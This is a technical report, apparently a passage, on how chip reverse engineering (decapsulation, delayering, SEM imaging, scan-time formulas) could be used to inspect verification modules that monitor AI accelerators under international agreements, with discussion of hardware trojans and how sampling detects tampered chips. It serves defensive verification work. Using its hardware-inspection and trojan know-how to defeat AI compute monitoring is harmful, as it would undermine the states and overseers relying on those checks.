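# Inspection effort, transistor count and process node in chip reverse engineering

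## Chips, process nodes and what it means to inspect a design

Chip reverse engineering means working out an integrated circuit's design from the finished chip. An analyst takes the chip out of its casing, strips off its layers one at a time, photographs each under a microscope and reads the circuit from the pictures. This process destroys the chip. Firms use it to study failed parts and to look for their own designs in competitors' products. Government agencies and defence contractors use it to check chips that reached them through long supply chains for hardware trojans, which are malicious changes made to a circuit during design or manufacture.

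In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) assume that an analyst with enough resources will succeed, and treat time and cost as the research question. Both depend largely on the chip's area, its transistor count and the size of its smallest features. Whoever orders a chip has some choice over all three, including feature size, because factories still run older production lines alongside the newest. This choice matters to states that want to check each other's use of AI hardware. They may need a small monitoring chip that all of them trust, and ordering it from an older line might let each state take samples apart and check everything in them.

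### From transistor to package

A digital chip is a network of electrical switches called transistors. Each transistor is a spot on a silicon surface where the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A handful of transistors wired together make a logic gate. A NAND gate, for instance, uses four transistors and outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. About twenty transistors make a flip-flop, which stores a single bit.

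Designers rarely draw transistors by hand. They assemble a chip from standard cells, ready-made layout blocks that each carry out one logic function and sit side by side in long rows. A chip may hold millions of cells but only hundreds of kinds, which makes inspection much easier. As Fyrbiak and colleagues describe it, an analyst identifies each kind of cell by hand once, and software then finds the other copies.

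A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, beneath layers of metal wiring separated by insulator. Wires run sideways within each layer, and vertical metal connections called vias join one layer to the next. The lowest wires are the finest and link neighbouring transistors, while the upper ones are wider and carry power and long-distance signals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, gives transistor counts ranging from hundreds of thousands into the billions.

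This stack and the small rectangle of silicon it sits on are called the die. A factory makes many dies at once on a round wafer, saws them apart and seals each in a package. The package, usually plastic, protects the die and connects it to a circuit board.

### From source code to silicon

A chip design starts as source code, written in a hardware description language, that specifies what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. A program turns this code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then gives the gates positions on the die and routes the wires, producing a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in the GDSII format. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a guide to how secure chips are made, calls this file "pretty much a giant layered image". The factory uses it to make masks, which work like stencils.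 Light shines through a mask onto the coated wafer and fixes the pattern of one layer, and the factory repeats this for each layer.

An inspector who works backwards from the finished layout gets a netlist without the names, comments and module hierarchy of the source code. Someone could also interfere at each step, whether in the source code, in the design software or at the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) traces the threats from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single countermeasure protects well enough against them.

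A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length such as 130 nm or 90 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The length once matched a real dimension on the chip, but below about 22 nm it no longer does. A "2 nm" chip, roughly the state of the art according to Flashbots, has no part that measures 2 nm. A smaller number still means more tightly packed transistors. Among older nodes, where names and dimensions roughly agree, the area of a circuit grows with the square of the length, so a circuit that fills 1 square millimetre at 28 nm would fill about 10 at 90 nm ((90/28)² ≈ 10.3).

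The factory supplies a separate design kit for each node, containing the standard cells for that process. Moving a design to an older node therefore means building a new layout from different cells, even if the source code stays the same. "Mature node" here means 28 nm and above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* uses the same boundary for "legacy chips".

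### A device that two rivals must trust

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), whether an international agreement on AI is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to defeat such checks to come from well-resourced states. Such a state may have its own chip designers and factories.

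A verification module is a small chip or device that measures or records what AI hardware does, so that another state can check compliance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one version, the Guarantee Processor. It would sit next to an AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs large models, and use data such as the accelerator's memory, network traffic and power use. It would check this data locally against an agreed rule and issue a signed certificate, so that the owner's sensitive data need not leave the device. Baker and colleagues also discuss simpler modules, such as network taps that log a sample of the traffic and sensors that record power draw.

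Each side has reason to distrust a module built by the other. If the inspecting state builds it, the data centre's owner must allow a rival's device near its most valuable models, and that device might contain a hidden channel for espionage or a means of sabotage. If the owner builds it, the inspecting state must trust readings from a rival's device. Using a company in a third country helps only if both sides trust that company and its government.

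Nuclear arms control faced the same problem decades ago. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead from the radiation it gives off, but the full measurement would expose the weapon's design. The proposed remedy is an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurement and shows only pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it contains no hidden switch that fakes a pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system, and attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics.

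Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues for avoiding the obstacle by using systems in which no digital chip has to be trusted by both sides. If the two sides do share a device, each must be able to examine it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a single open design, as simple as possible, and then physically scan the devices, with a more intensive tear-down of a random sample.

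Inspectors can take apart only a sample of the chips, because a chip that has been taken apart can no longer monitor anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes extensive tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand, with detailed imaging for some of those. If inspectors pick each device with probability *p* and *n* devices are bad, the chance that they pick at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1/1000, that chance is 63% with a thousand bad devices and about 1% with ten. Even if they pick a bad device, the imaging still has to reveal the change.

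These odds apply to an attacker who slips a few altered chips into an otherwise unaltered batch. If the layout file or the masks are altered, every chip made from those masks carries the alteration, so inspecting any one sample is enough. Full inspection, which here means imaging and checking every layer over the whole die on at least one sample of each design, is meant to find alterations to the layout file or masks.

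### Does the chip match, and is the design clean?

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that a manufactured chip matches its published layout and checking that the published design is free of backdoors. Either check is worth little alone, because an exact copy of a backdoored design contains the same backdoor, and a clean design offers no protection if the factory built something else.

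Layout comparison checks whether a manufactured chip matches its layout file. The inspector compares the file with an image of each layer of the chip and looks for shapes that appear in only one of them. Extra cells, missing vias and rerouted wires all show up as discrepancies. The inspector doesn't need to understand what the circuit does. The method is meant to catch changes made by the factory, or by anyone else who could alter the design after the parties agreed on the layout file. Some changes don't alter the drawn shapes. Cankaya points to a trojan that researchers made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that set the silicon's electrical behaviour.

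Comparing a chip with its layout will not reveal a backdoor that the designer drew into the layout, because the two will match. In a similar case from cryptography, many suspect that the National Security Agency planted a subtle weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers. A chip that implemented the standard faithfully would have had the weakness too. Finding such a flaw requires obtaining the netlist and working out what the circuit does.

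If a design is published, software can derive the netlist from the layout file instead of from photographs, which avoids the errors that dust or a blurred image would introduce. The inspector then checks that the silicon matches the layout file, that the layout file matches the netlist, and that the netlist matches source code that people can read. Baker and colleagues mention that the last two matches can also be checked by running the design software again to see whether it produces the same layout. They caution that the software may produce a different result on each run, and that it can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design.

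Analysing the netlist is laborious. Specialists call it a "sea of gates", as Karadağ and colleagues note, because nothing in it marks where one functional block ends and the next begins. Feature size barely affects this work, because a given circuit has a netlist of roughly the same length at 180 nm as at 5 nm. An older process therefore helps with the search for design backdoors only to the extent that it pushes designers towards smaller circuits.

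Work on the physical chip has six stages. Opening removes the package from around the die. Delayering removes the layers one at a time by chemical, mechanical or ion-beam methods. Imaging records each exposed layer, usually with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans the surface point by point with an electron beam. Because each picture covers only a small patch, aligning joins the patches into a complete image of each layer, then stacks the layers so that vias meet the right wires. Recognising turns grey pixels into wires, vias and transistors or whole cells. Extracting follows the connections to produce a netlist. Layout comparison can skip extracting, but an inspector without a trusted layout file needs all six stages.

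### The case for older processes

The mature-node proposal is to keep the AI accelerator on the newest process but build the verification module on an old one, publish the module's design, and let every party inspect random samples in full. An older process has larger features, which need less magnification, and thicker layers, which leave more margin for error in delayering. The module also has far fewer transistors than an accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly argues that the Guarantee Processor can be easier to audit than a full accelerator because it is smaller, simpler and less dependent on high performance.

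Published research gives the idea some support. Karadağ and colleagues could plot a node for 40 chip-imaging papers, most of which deal with processes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four cover the generation that began at about 22 nm, when manufacturers replaced flat transistors with raised fins, and none covers the transistor design that came next. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current nodes. Their survey covers the open literature, though, and intelligence agencies or commercial laboratories may be further along.

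Kütt and Glaser's prototype information barrier is the closest thing to a working example. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor. That chip has 4,237 transistors, features of about 8 micrometres (8,000 nm) and a die of 3.9 by 4.3 mm. Volunteers had already reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs of the die. The prototype runs at 1 MHz and can distinguish subtly different radiation signatures in two to three minutes.

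The precedent carries over only in part. Kütt and Glaser rely heavily on the age of the 6502, because nobody in the 1970s would have planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. The designers of a new module know what it is for and whom it will monitor, even if it is made on an old process, so inspection has to provide the confidence that the 6502's age provides.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Older processes give slower chips that use more power for the same work, and monitoring an accelerator can require a lot of computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a module that could ideally double-check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A 6502 is far too slow for that. The security drawback is harder to judge. A module that signs certificates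 has to hold a secret key, and an attacker who extracts the key can forge them. Features that are easy for an inspector to image may also be easy for an attacker to find and probe.

Whether an older process is worth using depends partly on how much inspection time it saves over the whole die, since each square millimetre takes less time to inspect but the same circuit covers a larger area. It also depends on how small a change layout comparison can detect at 90 nm, and whether it can still detect that change at 28 nm. Another question is how large a module can be before full inspection becomes impractical, and whether a module of that size is fast enough to monitor a modern accelerator. Finally, if the features are coarse enough for every inspector to read, something must keep the data centre's owner from reading them too, and it is an open question what that would be.

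## Opening a chip and removing its layers

Every step in opening a chip and removing its layers is irreversible. Fyrbiak and colleagues warn that a single scratch from laboratory dust can ruin a sample, and Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

### Taking off the package

Laboratories usually dissolve a plastic package in acid. Asadi's university lecture slides, *IC Reverse Engineering*, list sulphuric acid, nitric acid and mixtures. They also mention a microwave plasma that can leave intact the fine silver or copper wires between die and package, which an inspector needs only if the chip has to run again. For *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), researchers drilled the heat sink off a computer processor and freed the die with fuming nitric acid.

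Other packages are harder to work with. Some hold several dies under one metal lid, which the analyst has to mill away. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found nothing on opening ceramic packages. States that commission a verification module could avoid both problems by specifying a single die in an ordinary plastic package.

### One sample for the cross-section

Analysts often use the first die for a cross-section. They cut down through all the layers and examine the cut face under a scanning electron microscope. According to Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, the cross-section reveals the process node, materials and dimensions, which they need to know before removing any layers. A laboratory with a database of known processes may also be able to identify the one that produced the chip.

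Chips made with the same process share most of this profile, so one cross-section can serve for many designs. The factory could tell inspectors how thick each layer is, and inspectors who distrust the factory can check by cutting a single sample.

### Four ways to remove a layer

Wet etching dissolves one material and leaves the others. Ferric chloride, for example, dissolves copper but barely affects the thin tantalum film beneath it, so the etch stops there. *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* (Kimura, Waite and colleagues, 2021) rates wet etching as the cheapest method, although it produces hazardous waste. Most etching liquids work sideways as fast as they work downwards, so they undercut features and attack the die from its edges. They also leave the surface uneven, because the insulator remains around the holes where the metal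 was.

Polishing levels the surface. A machine presses the die against a rotating pad or abrasive film, usually with a slurry, and wears away metal and insulator together. If the die isn't exactly parallel to the pad, polishing cuts a wedge and exposes several layers at once. Corners and edges also wear faster than the centre. Kimura and colleagues say polishing demands the most operator skill and gives the least repeatable results.

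Plasma etching exposes the die to a reactive gas in a vacuum chamber. It can control depth to within tens of nanometres and etch mainly downwards, but the equipment costs much more than acid baths. Many plasma recipes etch only certain materials, and copper can contaminate the chamber. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits* describes a plasma that removes every material in a layer at about the same rate, which keeps the surface flatter.

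Ion milling knocks atoms off the surface with a beam of charged atoms. Douglass and Godin (2023), in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*, report that removal rates differ between materials by perhaps a factor of two, compared with several orders of magnitude for chemical etching. In tests on thin films, they matched the rates for aluminium and silicon oxide by setting the beam at about 70 degrees. A focused ion beam mills one small spot at a time and has to sweep across the area. Douglass and Godin, who work for a company that sells broad-beam machines, describe a beam 5 to 20 cm wide that etches a whole chip at once.

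Whichever method the operator uses, stopping too late destroys the layer they wanted to see. During polishing, the operator removes a little material, checks the die under a microscope and repeats. Thin oxide changes colour with its thickness, so even an optical microscope can show which parts of the die have lost less material. Ion milling allows more automatic control. In Douglass and Godin's machine, a mass spectrometer analyses the ejected atoms, and its copper signal rises each time the beam enters a copper layer. On a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks the fifth metal layer from the bottom.

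### What a few hundred nanometres of unevenness does

If polishing leaves one edge of a 5 mm wide die 300 nm lower than the opposite edge, the surface slopes by about 1 in 17,000.

In *High-fidelity chip delayering using green (515 nm) femtosecond lasers*, Mohammadi Anaei, Maniscalco and colleagues (2026) worked on an old microprocessor with three metal layers about 1,000 nm apart and transistor-level features about 930 nm wide. An error of 300 nm is less than a third of the distance between layers, so the operator can still expose one metal layer across the die without touching the next.

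Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) took apart a 45 nm chip in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node Serial Peripheral*. Its lowest metal layers are 136 to 175 nm thick, and most of the via layers between them are 115 to 160 nm thick, so one metal layer and one via layer together are 251 to 335 nm thick. The same 300 nm slope would therefore expose one metal layer at one edge of the die and the next metal layer at the other. Douglass and Godin put the thickness of the lowest metal layers on newer chips at tens of nanometres. If each layer were 40 nm thick, the slope would cut through seven or eight of them.

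An older process helps more with some kinds of unevenness than with others. Between the 45 nm chip, whose smallest feature is 40 nm, and the old microprocessor, feature width grows about 23-fold, but the gap between the lower metal layers grows only six- to nine-fold. A given circuit would be about 23 times as wide on the older process, so the same slope would do more harm there. These are only two chips, and the comparison may differ between 28 nm and 90 nm. An older process helps more clearly with faults that don't grow with the die, such as scratches, dust, rough patches and different etch rates for metal and insulator.

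Dies are also bent to begin with. In *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*, Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues measured a bow of 180 µm in a packaged die, roughly a thousand times the thickness of a low metal layer at 45 nm. The bow fell to 125 µm as they thinned the silicon from 775 to 25 µm, so their milling machine has to measure the shape repeatedly and follow it. It can thin a 25 by 25 mm die to within 1 or 2 µm of the circuit, with a surface roughness of about 3 nm. The remaining silicon is still thicker than several circuit layers.

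Newer chips also have more layers and a wider range of materials. The Aerospace Corporation's *Failure In A Haystack* reports up to 17 layers of wiring in modern chips. Asadi's recipe for an older aluminium chip needs etchants for aluminium, titanium and oxide. The 45 nm chip contains aluminium, copper and tungsten in four different insulators. In *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device* (2021), Kim, Tsao and colleagues also had to deal with cobalt, which tends to oxidise and so complicates electrical measurements. They describe it as a major challenge to stop hand polishing at the right layer.

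### From 130 nm to 45 nm

Researchers at Battelle, a US research institute, and the Air Force Research Laboratory have published work on both nodes, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Kimura, Scholl and colleagues delayered a commercial 130 nm microcontroller and recovered the layout of its read-only memory and one communications block (*A Decomposition Workflow for Integrated Circuit Verification and Validation*, 2020). Waite, Scholl and colleagues then targeted a serial peripheral interface, a small block that exchanges data with other chips, on a 130 nm memory chip (*IC Decomposition and Imaging Metrics to Optimize Design File Recovery*, 2020).

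That chip has 16 layers to record: seven of metal, seven of vias, the polysilicon that forms the transistors' gates, and the active silicon beneath. Kimura and colleagues describe exposing them from the top using only polishing and wet etching. The operator polishes away the insulator to reveal a metal layer, images it, dissolves the metal with acid and repeats the process for the next layer. A final wet etch removes what remains above the active silicon.

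Patel and colleagues attempted the same kind of block at 45 nm, where the chip has 24 feature layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias, and one each of transistor contacts, polysilicon and active silicon. They needed a wider range of methods and had to approach the lowest layers from the back of the chip. In the table, M1 is the lowest metal layer and V1 is the via layer directly above it.

| Layers | Thickness of each | How Patel and colleagues removed or exposed them |
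|---|---|---|
| M11, aluminium | 2,225 nm | Polishing with a diamond film |
| M10 to M5, copper | 175–1,200 nm | Polishing with a silica slurry |
| M4 to M1, copper | 136–175 nm | Polishing with a slurry adapted to copper |
| V9 to V2, copper | 115–1,600 nm | Wet etching with ferric chloride |
| V1, copper | 115 nm | Vapour etching and a focused ion beam, from the back |
| Contacts, tungsten | 250 nm | Vapour etching, a focused ion beam and ferric chloride |
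| Polysilicon and active silicon | 65 and 80 nm | Vapour etching and a focused ion beam, from the back |

They left out V10 because it had no identifiable features in their target region.

The method changed because the silica particles in the usual slurry are about 50 nm across and the smallest features on M4 to M1 measure 70 to 100 nm, so one stray particle can hide or destroy a feature. The slurry also smeared soft copper across neighbouring wires. Adding a chemical that slows copper removal reduced the smearing. At V1, the vias had too little contrast with the insulator, and the tungsten contacts below showed through in the image.

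To reach the lowest layers, Patel and colleagues turned the chip over, ground the silicon down to about 70 µm and removed the rest with xenon difluoride, a vapour that etches silicon much faster than silicon oxide. A buried layer of oxide under this chip's transistors stopped the vapour before it reached them. In the many chips without this layer, the vapour would etch the transistors too. Making a verification module with a silicon-on-insulator process, which includes the oxide layer, could therefore make the module easier to inspect from the back.

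The target region measured only about 500 by 100 µm, or 0.05 square millimetres. This work is good evidence that specialists can expose nearly every layer at 45 nm, but weaker evidence that they can inspect a whole chip, because a tilt too small to matter across half a millimetre could ruin a die 5 mm wide.

### Starting from the back at 10 nm

Working from the back of the chip exposes the finest layers first, while the surface is most even. Principe and colleagues used this approach on a 65 nm Opteron processor and avoided polishing through the upper metal layers. Machines that thin the chip from the back can leave as little as 0.5 to 1.5 µm of silicon, according to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023). A single image of the transistor layer from this side can be useful without further delayering.

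DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, start by grinding the silicon to a thickness below 5 µm. An electron microscope can then show which areas of silicon carry which type of dopant. Next, xenon difluoride removes the remaining silicon, including the transistors' raised fins, and stops at the oxide trenches that separate the transistors. An inspector who wants to examine the fins therefore needs another sample or another method.

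From there the team scanned an argon ion beam, about 200 µm wide, over the chip. Water vapour on the surface evens out the rates at which the beam removes different materials. To know when to stop, they measured the ultraviolet light that the surface gives off under the beam. This light has one wavelength for the oxide and another for copper and tungsten.

They call the method highly successful across the full chip, and their images show individual vias and wires in the lowest layers. But areas with many capacitors built up electrical charge and etched more slowly, so remnants of the layer above were still there when the surroundings were clean. Leftover metal can later look like a connection. The second metal layer also varied in brightness along its wires, which made extraction with conventional software difficult or even impossible. The team planned to neutralise the charge with a flood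 of electrons and had more hope for AI-based image recognition.

### Lasers for the bulk of the material

Lasers can do much of the slow removal. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues cut to just above the target layer with extremely short laser pulses, then finished with a focused ion beam. They describe the laser as "orders of magnitude faster" than the ion beam. In *Advanced semiconductor packaging calls for advanced failure analysis solutions*, Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises a speedup of about 400 times for a machine it sells.

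The largest time savings are in thick material. In *Integrated femtosecond-laser workflow*, Mohammadi Anaei, Maniscalco and colleagues (2026) removed plastic moulding at 19.2 cubic millimetres per minute. At that rate, a 10 by 10 by 1 mm cover would take just over five minutes. They removed memory dies at 0.96 and copper-rich package layers at 0.54 cubic millimetres per minute. The surfaces had an average roughness of between 3.2 and 12.2 µm, which is far too coarse for separating the layers of a modern die. The team cut the device's 5 nm processor in cross-section but left delayering it for future work.

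Results on the old three-metal microprocessor were better but uneven. The green laser exposed the top metal layer cleanly. It exposed the second layer well in two of the four types of region the researchers distinguished. In the other two, it sometimes removed part or all of that layer, even though the metal layers were about 1 µm apart. A laser alone can't yet prepare a whole die for full inspection, even at a very old node, but it can shorten the work before polishing or ion milling begins.

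### What a laboratory pays once and what it pays for each chip

Equipment is the largest one-off cost. Karadağ and colleagues put preparation and imaging equipment at millions of dollars but don't give separate prices for the two. Patel and colleagues, DiBattista and colleagues, and Douglass and Godin don't give prices for their machines.

A laboratory also has to develop a delayering recipe for each manufacturing process. It has to examine a cross-section, choose slurries and etchants, and do trial runs to learn what each layer looks like when removal should stop. Each new design needs some further tuning, because dense wiring, memory arrays and capacitors wear away at different rates. If the parties made all their modules on one process, they could share a recipe and practise on spare chips before working on the ones they need to inspect.

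Each sample has to be opened, thinned, stripped of layers and checked, and the time this takes depends heavily on whether the method treats the whole die at once. Patel and colleagues took 10 to 15 minutes to remove about 50 nm over 0.05 mm² with a focused ion beam. At that rate, a 5 by 5 mm die would take 83 to 125 hours for every 50 nm of depth. Principe and colleagues needed 7 to 10 minutes per layer for an 800 by 800 µm area, which scales to about 5 to 6.5 hours per layer for the same die. Douglass and Godin's broad beam etches an entire chip in a few minutes to a few tens of minutes per step.

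None of these figures covers a whole job from package to transistors. The closest is the estimate in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that acquiring and processing the layout of a complete processor would take several months, including delayering, imaging and analysis.

It is even harder to estimate how many chips are spoiled. Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2017), in *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside*, say that it is difficult to maintain a high success rate with hand polishing and focused ion beams. Neither Patel and colleagues nor DiBattista and colleagues report how many chips they spoiled. The chance of success depends heavily on the number of layers. If an operator exposes each layer successfully 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through all 16 layers of the 130 nm chip on one sample is 44% (0.95¹⁶),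 and the chance for the 24 layers at 45 nm is 29%.

A second sample from the same masks helps a great deal, because an inspector can use it to replace layers lost from the first. If each layer has a 95% chance of success and each failure spoils only one layer, two samples together give a complete set of 24 layers about 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a die polished into a wedge loses several layers together. The 95% is only an illustration, and a laboratory would have to measure its own rate on practice chips.

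For a small module on a mature process, the effort looks manageable. The 130 nm work needed only polishing and acid, which both act on the whole die at once, so a larger die adds little time as long as the operator can keep it flat. Imaging a larger die does take longer, because the electron microscope has to cover every square millimetre of every layer.

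## Imaging time, chip area and feature size

A scanning electron microscope pauses its beam at each point of the chip while a detector measures the electrons that come off the surface. This measurement becomes the grey value of one pixel. The pause, or dwell time, often lasts a microsecond or two. After scanning a patch, typically 100 to 200 µm wide, the microscope moves the chip on a motorised stage and images the next patch.

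These patches, or tiles, have to overlap because the stage is too inaccurate for analysts to place them edge to edge, according to James, who describes working practice at the reverse-engineering firm TechInsights. Software finds the same shapes in the overlapping strips and shifts one tile until they line up. On a very advanced chip, an alignment error of 3 nm can connect the wrong wires. Repetitive patterns can produce several plausible matches, so the software often has to compare more than one edge of a tile.

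### A formula for the scan

The scan time is roughly the number of pixels multiplied by the dwell time:

*T* = *L* × *A* × *t* × (1 + *o*) / *p*²

*L* is the number of layers, *A* the area, *t* the dwell time, *p* the width of one pixel on the chip, and *o* the extra share of pixels caused by overlap. If tiles overlap by 10% along each edge, each adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its area to the finished picture, so *o* is about 0.23. Moving the stage adds a short delay for every tile.

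*Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) reports a scan that can be used to check the formula. The scan covered one layer of a 9.3 by 10.4 mm chip made at 45 nm, with pixels about 65 nm wide, a dwell time of 1 µs and 10% overlap between tiles. The formula predicts 7.8 hours, and the scan took 8.5 hours. The difference is about half a second for each of the 4,524 tiles, which is a plausible time for moving the stage.

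The right pixel size depends on the chip's features. James recommends at least 5 to 10 pixels across each feature. If *F* is the feature size and *k* the number of pixels across it, then *p* = *F*/*k* and the formula becomes:

*T* = *L* × *A* × *t* × (1 + *o*) × *k*² / *F*²

For a fixed area, halving the feature size quadruples the scan time. This is the usual reason for expecting older chips to be faster to inspect.

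But a given circuit takes up more area on an older process. Suppose it has *N* standard cells, and each covers *c* squares with sides of length *F*. Its area is then *A* = *N* × *c* × *F*², and substituting this into the formula gives:

*T* = *L* × *N* × *c* × *t* × (1 + *o*) × *k*²

Feature size cancels out, so each cell needs *c* × *k*² pixels per layer whether the process node is 180 nm or 28 nm. The number of tiles and the total stage delay also stay the same, except that the stage moves slightly farther on the larger die.

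### One million cells

The example uses a rough value of *c* = 1,000, because a cell 30 feature widths tall and 33 wide would cover about that many squares. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) gives the height of a common type of 28 nm cell as 0.8 µm, or about 29 feature widths. The cells on Courbon's 45 nm chip are about 42 feature widths tall. The true value of *c* varies between cell libraries and with the mix of small gates and large flip-flops.

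With one million cells, 5 pixels per feature, a dwell time of 1 µs and 10% overlap, each layer requires 31 billion pixels, which take 8.6 hours to scan. Sixteen layers, as on the 130 nm memory chip in the previous section, take 137 hours, or nearly six days of continuous scanning. Stage delays like Courbon's would add about 11 hours. At one byte per pixel, the images fill 31 GB per layer and about 490 GB in total. With 10 pixels per feature, the scan would take 23 days and produce 2 TB.

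| Process | Pixel size | Area of one million cells | Time per layer for one million cells | Cells on a 10 mm² die | Time per layer for a 10 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 36 nm | 32.4 mm² | 8.6 hours | 0.3 million | 2.6 hours |
| 90 nm | 18 nm | 8.1 mm² | 8.6 hours | 1.2 million | 10.6 hours |
| 45 nm | 9 nm | 2.0 mm² | 8.6 hours | 4.9 million | 42 hours |
| 28 nm | 5.6 nm | 0.8 mm² | 8.6 hours | 12.8 million | 109 hours |

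An inspector needs as many pixels per gate at a mature node as at a newer one. If two states move an agreed design from 28 nm to 90 nm, the die becomes ten times as large, but each layer takes the same time to scan.

A mature node does limit how many gates fit on a die. A 10 mm² die has room for about a tenth as many cells at 90 nm as at 28 nm, which leaves less circuitry to inspect. But the parties could get the same limit at 28 nm by agreeing on a die of about 1 mm². The benefit of an older process is partly discipline, because every additional function takes up a noticeable amount of silicon and designers have a stronger reason to leave it out.

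Older chips also tend to have fewer layers. The 45 nm chip in the previous section has 24 feature layers, and with that many, the million-cell circuit would take 206 hours to scan, instead of 137 hours with 16 layers. Both totals are too high because the upper wires are wider and need fewer pixels. If half of the 16 layers had features twice as wide, the scan would take 86 hours.

Finally, cheaper microscopes are enough for older chips. An 18 nm pixel is easy for an electron microscope to achieve, while Kimura and colleagues put a pixel of 1 nm or less at the limit of the best available machines. Coarser pixels also make tiles easier to align, since a 3-pixel error is 54 nm on a 90 nm chip but 3 nm on a chip that needs 1 nm pixels.

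Inspectors can save far more time by imaging at lower resolution. Courbon used pixels wider than the chip's smallest features, but the images still showed the outlines of whole cells. Imaging the same layer at 5 pixels per feature would have taken more than 18 days instead of one night. Courbon had dissolved all the wiring in hydrofluoric acid, leaving only the source and drain areas of the transistors. Images like these can reveal an added or replaced cell if its outline differs, but they can't reveal a rerouted wire. Full inspection requires the finer pixels and images of the other layers.

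### Where feature size stops cancelling

The cancellation works only if *t*, *k* and *c* stay about the same from one process to the next. Dwell time is the first to change, because focusing a beam more finely usually reduces its current, and fewer electrons then reach each pixel in a microsecond. Random noise falls only with the square root of the number of electrons counted, so halving it takes four times the dwell time.

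There is some evidence of this problem within the mature range. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed a public set of electron microscope images of four chips from 90 to 28 nm. The 28 nm images were much noisier, and the vias stood out less from their surroundings. A simple brightness threshold located the vias on the three older chips, but for the 28 nm chip the researchers used a method more than ten times slower. If inspectors don't spend extra time at the microscope, they may have to spend it on image analysis.

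The choice of detector also affects dwell time. Backscattered electrons come from slightly below the surface, and James notes that they separate materials more clearly and show less of the damage left by delayering. They also require a stronger beam and longer dwell times than secondary electrons, which come from the surface.

At advanced nodes, the node name is no longer a useful value for *F*. James describes a Samsung phone processor whose lowest wires repeat every 36 nm, with 6 nm gaps between them. The 36 nm repeat distance largely determines how tightly the circuit packs, but the 6 nm gap determines the pixel size. Fitting six pixels across that gap requires 1 nm pixels. If the wires and gaps were equally wide, the gap would be 18 nm and 3 nm pixels would be enough, so the same circuit would need one-ninth as many pixels. A mature node needs fewer pixels per gate than a chip like this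 one.

Once the pixels are smaller than the spot from which the electron beam draws its signal, adding more of them makes the files larger without adding detail.

### Does scan time grow exponentially?

In their 2021 article, Kimura and colleagues expect the time needed to scan one layer to rise "exponentially" at advanced nodes, from hours to weeks. With a dwell time of 2 µs, they estimate that scanning 1 mm² of a 130 nm chip with 25 nm pixels takes 8 hours, while scanning 1 mm² of a 14 nm chip with 1 nm pixels takes a little over 29 days.

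These estimates differ by a factor of about 87, close to the (130/14)² = 86 expected if imaging time scales with the inverse square of the named node size. The pixel sizes imply a factor of 25² = 625. If overlap adds 25%, the formula reproduces the estimate of 29 days for the 14 nm chip but gives only 1.1 hours for the 130 nm chip, so the 8-hour estimate looks too high.

"Exponentially" is defensible if it refers to successive generations of chips. Manufacturers traditionally shrank features by about 30% each generation, which roughly doubled the number of pixels needed to image a given area. That repeated doubling is exponential growth, but scan time still depends on the inverse square of the feature size.

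The comparison also keeps the area fixed. If density followed the node names, the 14 nm chip would hold about 86 times as many gates per square millimetre. The imaging time per gate would then rise about sevenfold (625/86), because the example uses 14 pixels per nominal feature at 14 nm and about 5 at 130 nm. The sevenfold increase would apply to inspecting a particular circuit, while the 625-fold increase applies to inspecting a die of a particular size.

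### More beams

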